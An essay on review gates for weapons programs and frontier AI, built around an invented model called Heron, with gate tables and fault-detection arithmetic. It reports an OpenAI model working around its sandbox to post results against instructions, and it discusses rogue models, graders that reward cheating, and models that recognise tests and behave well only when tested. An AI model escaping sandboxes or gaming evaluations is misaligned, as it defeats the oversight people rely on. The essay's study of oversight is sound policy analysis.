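GAO prefers the way successful companies develop products such as cars and satellites, in repeated cycles. Suppose the Army wants a drone that can scout, jam radios and guide missiles. Under the linear approach, it would write all three abilities into the requirements and wait until everything worked. Under the iterative approach, the team would do roughly the following:

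1. It models the design on a computer and asks soldiers which ability they need most.
2. It builds prototypes and tests the hardware and software together in realistic conditions.
3. It stops changing the hardware once the drone does enough to be useful, for example once it can scout reliably, and starts production. GAO calls this version the minimum viable product.
4. It adds jamming and missile guidance to later versions as those technologies mature.

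There is still a gate, because managers repeatedly decide whether the product deserves more money, and they have a working version to judge. They can also remove an immature technology from the current version without cancelling the project, which GAO calls an off-ramp. A manager who doubts the jammer then has a better option than approving the whole drone or delaying all of it.

Most weapons programs do not work this way. Of the 48 that GAO assessed, 16 had or were planning a full minimum viable product. Almost all said they used or planned to use feedback from the people who would operate the weapon, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep those people involved. Of the 23 programs on the middle tier, which is meant to be fast, 14 had no plans for a minimum viable product.

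The evidence for the iterative approach is also limited. GAO studied 14 companies that it chose for their awards, reputation for innovation and financial success, so its sample would have missed any that used the same methods and failed. Some weapons are also hard to deliver in small steps. A submarine, for example, has to be safe underwater from its first voyage. The approach is plausible and addresses real faults in the old one, but nobody has yet shown that it would make the Pentagon's largest programs faster or cheaper.

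### The 2025 reforms and the cost of delay

In November 2025 the Pentagon began a large reform of its own. The Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum that prioritizes delivering weapons quickly and calls for maximum flexibility in how officials buy them. Another memorandum abolished the department's central system for setting weapon requirements and gave the military services 90 days to start reviewing their own systems. A strategy published the same month would replace the formal analysis of alternatives that programs complete before Milestone A, adjust test plans to each program's size and type, and manage related weapons as a group.

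The strategy would also add some control by using plans for maturing technology to guide and oversee middle-tier programs, which is close to what GAO wants. But it suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could look only at how well the parts fit together. That would work for a prototype made of proven parts but could miss the main risk in one with an unproven engine.

GAO said in June 2026 that it was too soon to see tangible results. Staffing may become a problem, since most of the programs in GAO's July assessment reported difficulties with their acquisition workforce, and most weren't replacing people who had left. A program that has lost its engineers will have trouble judging prototypes every few months, as frequent small decisions require.

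The reformers' best argument is that delay also does harm, though no gate records it as a failure. Troops use the old weapon while its replacement is under review. The Air Force has had to spend money keeping decades-old KC-135 tankers flying because their replacement is late, which leaves less money to fix the replacement. GAO calls this a vicious cycle, and reviews as long as those in the 2015 study of milestone paperwork add to it.

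This is a good argument against slow gates but a weaker one against strict gates, because the Pentagon could drop most of the documents from a review and still refuse to start full development until a prototype worked.

In AI, the usual version of this argument is that a careful developer or country loses ground to its rivals. Even short reviews can add up. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that never pauses. If a two-week review stops all the developer's other progress, it loses about a thirteenth of its lead. With four such reviews a year, the lead is gone in a little over three years.

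That is a real drawback, but skipping reviews can also delay work by leading to incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered in the summer of 2026. If a serious incident would stop the same work for two months, a two-week review saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than about 23 percentage points. Few reviews will achieve that. But this calculation leaves out the harm an incident does to other people, and preventing that harm is the main reason to have the review.

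Anyone who uses the rivalry argument against a particular gate should therefore say how long the gate takes, how much work it stops and how large the lead is. Rivals that agreed to similar gates would lose less ground to one another, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

### What carries over to AI

The defense studies measure money and time rather than harm, so the ratio between 34.9 and 4.8 percent is not a good estimate of how much a safety gate for AI would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Costs are also much easier to study than catastrophes, because every finished weapons program has a final price, while a gate that prevents one catastrophe in 50 years would produce almost no data. Near misses, such as a model that gets out of its sandbox without doing damage, are a better measure for AI because they should happen more often.

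Two findings should still apply fairly well despite this difference. McNicol's evidence that much of the trouble was already in the estimates accepted at Milestone B should apply to any project whose sponsors write the case for it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a low cost estimate is a confident claim that the safeguards will be ready in time. Packard's reforms also seem to have worked mainly by reducing extreme failures, which are what an AI gate most needs to prevent. This second finding is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of programs and concerns costs rather than injuries.

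A gate can also look successful because projects become less ambitious. The Pentagon could eliminate most overruns by buying only old designs, and an AI company could avoid most incidents by releasing weak models. McNicol points out that a weapon's performance usually matters more than its cost growth. Anyone judging an AI gate should therefore record any useful work it delayed or prevented, as well as the faults it caught.

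The Pentagon can also refuse to buy the next batch of a weapon, but no single customer has that power over a frontier developer. GAO advises releasing money only as a product proves itself. A developer would have to turn that advice into a rule for its own chips, such as a small allocation for a first training run and a larger one after the safeguards pass a test. An outsider could enforce such a rule only through a law or a contract.

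The lesson about competition applies whether the money is public or private. Pentagon reviewers approved more unrealistic plans when the military services were competing hardest for money. AI companies compete for customers, investors and chips, and their reviewers will probably face the most pressure just after a rival has released something better. A company could prepare by setting a minimum review length and requiring the board to approve any exception.

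Much of GAO's iterative approach suits AI, because developers already work in short cycles. The off-ramp is especially useful. If the safeguards for a model's internet access aren't ready, the company can release the model without internet access and add it later. But failing fast makes sense only when the company would lose little more than a prototype and some money. For steps that a company can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the older advice to prove the technology before committing still seems right.

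The last large difference is that AI gates could produce evidence much sooner. McNicol needed programs from 45 years to find an effect, and by the time a weapons program is finished, the officials who approved it have usually left. If five developers each trained four models a year and each model went through three gates, there would be 60 decisions a year, and within months people could compare many of them with how the models later behaved.

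Developers could run the experiment that the Pentagon never did. They could put every model through the normal review, then randomly choose half of the lower-risk projects for a second review by an independent team. If the second team regularly found serious faults that the normal review had missed, developers would know that their gates were too weak. If it found almost nothing in two years, that would be a reason to drop the extra review, provided that someone had planted a few known faults to check that the team could find them.

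## A worked example: gates for one frontier model

Before running an experiment on gates, somebody has to specify them in full, including what happens when a deadline passes. Suppose a company already sells one frontier model and wants to build a much stronger one called Heron. The company, the model and all the limits in the table are invented to show how the choices fit together.

| | Training gate | Threshold gate | Internal gate | Release gate |
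|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company is about to start a pretraining run with more than twice the compute of its last one | During reinforcement learning, a test score reaches a warning level, or a serious incident occurs | Heron is about to get network access or company data, even for a test | The company plans to give customers access or publish the weights |
| Evidence | Safety case with a forecast of Heron's abilities, a security test and planned stopping points | Tests of the current version, monitoring records and a dissent report | Attacks on the sandbox and monitors, then a 21-day trial with 50 staff | Incidents from internal use, an outside evaluation and attacks on the misuse filters |
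| Decider | Chief scientist and head of safety; either can refuse | The same two and an outside evaluator; each can refuse | Head of security, after internal audit has checked the records | Board committee; a government test office can impose one hold |
| Time limit | 14 days | 7 days | 10 days before the trial and 10 after it | 30 days from the day reviewers get full access |
| If the limit passes | The run doesn't start | The run stays paused | Access stays as it is | The company may offer Heron to a few vetted users but can't publish the weights |
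| What reopens the decision | A security flaw, or results well above the forecast | A priority alert, or a doubling of the compute used for reinforcement learning | Heron exceeds its permissions, or gets new tools or more training | A serious incident, a way around the filters, new tools or more training |

People would probably argue most about what happens when the time limit passes. At three of these gates, a reviewer can block Heron by doing nothing, which a company racing its competitors would dislike. Such a company could send overdue decisions to the board instead of treating silence as a refusal. The release gate is more lenient because the company can withdraw Heron from a few vetted users within minutes.

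### Before the training run

The company decides alone at the training gate because nobody can test Heron yet, and an outsider would have to rely on the same forecasts. The company's safety case could be useful to officials later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes involving the government from the start and increasing its role in phases. Companies would first notify officials of any training run above a compute threshold, about 10²⁶ operations when Belfield wrote. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A company that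 refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

Under this plan, officials would gain experience before getting a veto. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and by then Heron would be long obsolete. Belfield also assumes that compute will keep driving progress and admits that the plan would be less convincing if better algorithms became the main driver. Heron's trigger has the same weakness, so anyone who expects better algorithms to matter more should add a trigger based on the model's predicted capabilities.

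Smith considers a single license for the whole project as well as a license for each stage. A government could also require a license only for release but refuse it if the company had trained the model carelessly. That would need the fewest officials and might still make companies careful, but any refusal would come after the model had been trained. Smith suggests that the Commerce Department or the Energy Department could house the licensing office, and thinks speed may be the office's most important quality.

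### During reinforcement learning

The warning level has to be lower than the danger threshold because Heron keeps learning between tests. If its score can rise four points from one test to the next, the warning level should be at least four points below the threshold.

A serious incident also triggers the gate, whatever the scores are. In July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts thought the models involved might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. The experts could have been wrong, but if a company has to decide how dangerous a model is before pausing, training may continue while people argue about the rating. The incident trigger stops Heron's run before the rating is settled.

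In *AI Regulation*, a flowchart for national rules, Avin proposes that a developer start with the smallest useful version of a model. After an outside evaluator examined it, the developer would train larger versions in steps, submitting each for evaluation. If dangerous behavior appeared unexpectedly, the developer would stop development, tell the regulator, publish an alert for other developers and fund research into the cause. Avin would also make it a serious crime to train a model in the highest risk category.

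Heron's developer could repair the fault and resume. That seems reasonable for something like a broken grader that rewarded cheating, but a team in a hurry might train away the visible symptom and leave the cause. The developer should therefore have to show what caused the behavior before resuming. According to 卜, OpenAI's training guidelines suggest two ways to investigate: removing selected parts of the training to see whether the behavior disappears, and rerunning the model from the same point to see how often it recurs.

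### Before internal use

Smith, Belfield and Avin don't include a separate gate for internal use. Companies' rules on internal use can also be limited. For example, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Staff get access to Heron in two steps because limited internal use provides the best evidence about wider internal use. The head of security decides because the head of research would gain most from a quick approval. A researcher might object that 21 days is a long time to withhold a tool that could speed up every project in the company.

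Others would object that the company still decides alone. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their models and facilities. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' plants, watching weapons being built. Examiners already on site could take part in this gate without adding much delay, though the government would have to find and pay people with the right skills.

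### Before release

The government's role in the release gate is up to Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government the power to block models and AI companies a legal duty of care. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes Anthropic's narrower draft bill, which would require an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

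The Anthropic draft also has a deadline that would improve Heron's gate. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Under Heron's current rules, an evaluator could find something alarming on day 5 and not disclose it until the final report on day 30.

Avin is stricter about publishing weights. The developer would keep exclusive control of the model for some years, gradually expanding access and watching for misuse. Outside auditors would then decide whether to allow an open release or have a national body or an international group take over the model. Heron's board committee could approve publication on the first day. People who value open models would find Avin's wait far too long, since a frontier model is out of date within a year. But the auditors would have years of evidence from real use, which Heron's committee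 would lack.

### The comparison with drug approval

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Congress in 2023 that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA requires companies to test a new drug in stages before it decides whether they may sell the drug. Companies normally test for basic safety in healthy people first, then for safety and effectiveness in patients. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* and stress that it combines required testing with a veto.

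The combination changes what companies do long before the regulator makes a decision. A company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has reason to behave well, since most of its profit will come from newer drugs that the same regulator has not yet judged. Both incentives should also affect AI developers, who always have another model in development.

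Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits the drug system badly in other ways:

- A drug is one molecule, and thousands of patients take the same thing. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product. Heron's reopening rules deal with this, but they could lead to a review every few weeks.
- A failed drug sits on a shelf and harms nobody. Someone can steal and use an unreleased model, so a regulator may have to approve training as well as release.
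- Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. AI testers mostly check for dangers that someone has already imagined. Bank regulators had the same trouble before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.
- Outsiders usually know that a drug trial is taking place. An AI company can test a model without telling anyone.

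Approval is still possible despite these problems. Frontier training needs huge data centers, which are hard to hide, and regulators can more easily watch a few large companies than hundreds of small ones. Some critics of licensing would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation instead, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies face lawsuits as well as the FDA, so a government can use both.

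The drug record also shows that conditions attached to an approval may go unmet. Companies promised the FDA 85 further studies of new drugs it approved in 2008, but a descriptive study found that they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. If Heron's committee approves a release subject to more testing, it should set a date on which access shrinks automatically unless the results have arrived.

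### What a second gate adds

How much safer four gates are than one depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a serious fault, and that a gate catches 70 percent of faulty models and wrongly holds 10 percent of sound ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the fault and the gate lets 30 of them through. It also passes 810 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model which passed is faulty is therefore 30 / 840, or about 3.6 percent. In general, if a share *f* of models is faulty, the gate catches a share *c* of those and wrongly holds a share *h* of sound models, the chance is

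*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*)]

The table compares ways to improve on that result. "Half-shared errors" means that the second gate's verdict is a copy of the earlier one half the time and is independent otherwise.

| Arrangement | Faulty models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passed model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Two gates with the same evidence and errors | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
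| Two gates with half-shared errors | About 20 | About 770 | 2.5% |
| Two gates with independent errors | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| One gate that catches 90% of faults | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

A second gate that reuses the same evidence and makes the same errors delays the release without making it safer. A developer with money for one more review should spend it on a new source of evidence. Heron's release committee would add nothing by only rereading the results from the threshold gate. It will learn more from staff who have used Heron for three weeks and from outsiders who have attacked its filters.

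One gate that catches 90 percent of faults is as safe as two independent gates and holds 90 sound models instead of 171. Adding a gate may still be better, because a team that has worked for years to catch 70 percent may not know how to reach 90.

The false alarms will also lead developers to push back against the gate. Of the 160 models that a single gate holds, 90 (56 percent) are sound, so Heron's developers will be right more often than not when they complain about a hold, even though the gate is working as designed. If every false hold lasts 30 days and the model then proceeds, two independent gates delay a sound model by six days on average.

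The calculation assumes that a fault is present from the start. More training between gates can create a new fault, and the earlier approval is no evidence that the model lacks it.

### A fault that appears only in internal use

OpenAI had a fault like this in 2026, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. In one case its instructions were to post some results only on Slack, but a public benchmark's rules called for submitting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

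OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Suppose Heron has the same fault, and it appears in one long task out of 5,000. The training gate can't catch it because there is no model yet. The threshold gate misses it if its test tasks last only half an hour. In the internal trial, 50 people each give Heron 20 long tasks a day for 21 days, or 21,000 tasks in all. The fault should appear about four times. If the monitors notice it whenever it appears, the trial has a 98.5 percent chance of catching it at least once.

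The internal gate therefore catches this fault, but only after Heron has done something it shouldn't. The company would also have found the fault by giving Heron to all its staff at once, but that would have exposed far more people and systems. Testers at the release gate can now add the new cases to their tests.

Showing that the repair worked is harder. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But a model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, so Heron's head of security should ask for a second trial before giving everyone access.

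### A reviewer who depends on the developer

Now suppose Heron's outside evaluator works under an agreement that the company can end. The company shows the evaluator's staff one version of Heron and a selection of its monitoring records that omits an attempt to escape the sandbox. The staff honestly report that they found nothing serious, and the run passes the threshold gate. Their approval looks like an independent check, but it repeats the company's error because they saw only what the company selected.

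The internal gate can catch this omission if the auditors compare the original records with what the evaluator received, but not if they rely on the same selection. The release gate can also catch it, but only if the government test office has a legal right to the records and doesn't also depend on the company's goodwill.

When access is voluntary, a company can give evaluators less than it promised, as Mowshowitz notes OpenAI did with its first outside assessors. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but evaluators could still hope that a good report would win them another contract.

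Heron's developer could fix much of this without a new law by agreeing that the threshold gate's seven days start only when the evaluator confirms in writing that it has every record it asked for.

### A fault that passes every gate

Some faults would get through even if every reviewer were independent and had full access. Suppose Heron does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million, in circumstances that no tester has imagined. The internal trial of 21,000 tasks has about a 2 percent chance of revealing the harmful behavior. If customers give Heron 10 million tasks a day after release, it will happen about ten times daily.

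A model that hides its aims is even harder to catch. Avin says the flowchart doesn't address deception that emerges without warning between two training steps. If Heron learned to recognize tests and behaved well in all of them, its results would look reassuring at all four gates.

The company then has to rely on noticing the harm and stopping it. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could limit the damage from a model running on the company's own computers, but it wouldn't affect copies of published weights.

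A slow release would help the company catch the rare fault. If it allowed only 100,000 tasks a day at first, Heron would complete a million in ten days, with a 63 percent chance of showing the fault at least once. After 30 days the chance would be 95 percent. The company should therefore keep the weights private at least until Heron has done several million monitored tasks, although a model that would misbehave only when given one particular opportunity might still behave perfectly in all of them.
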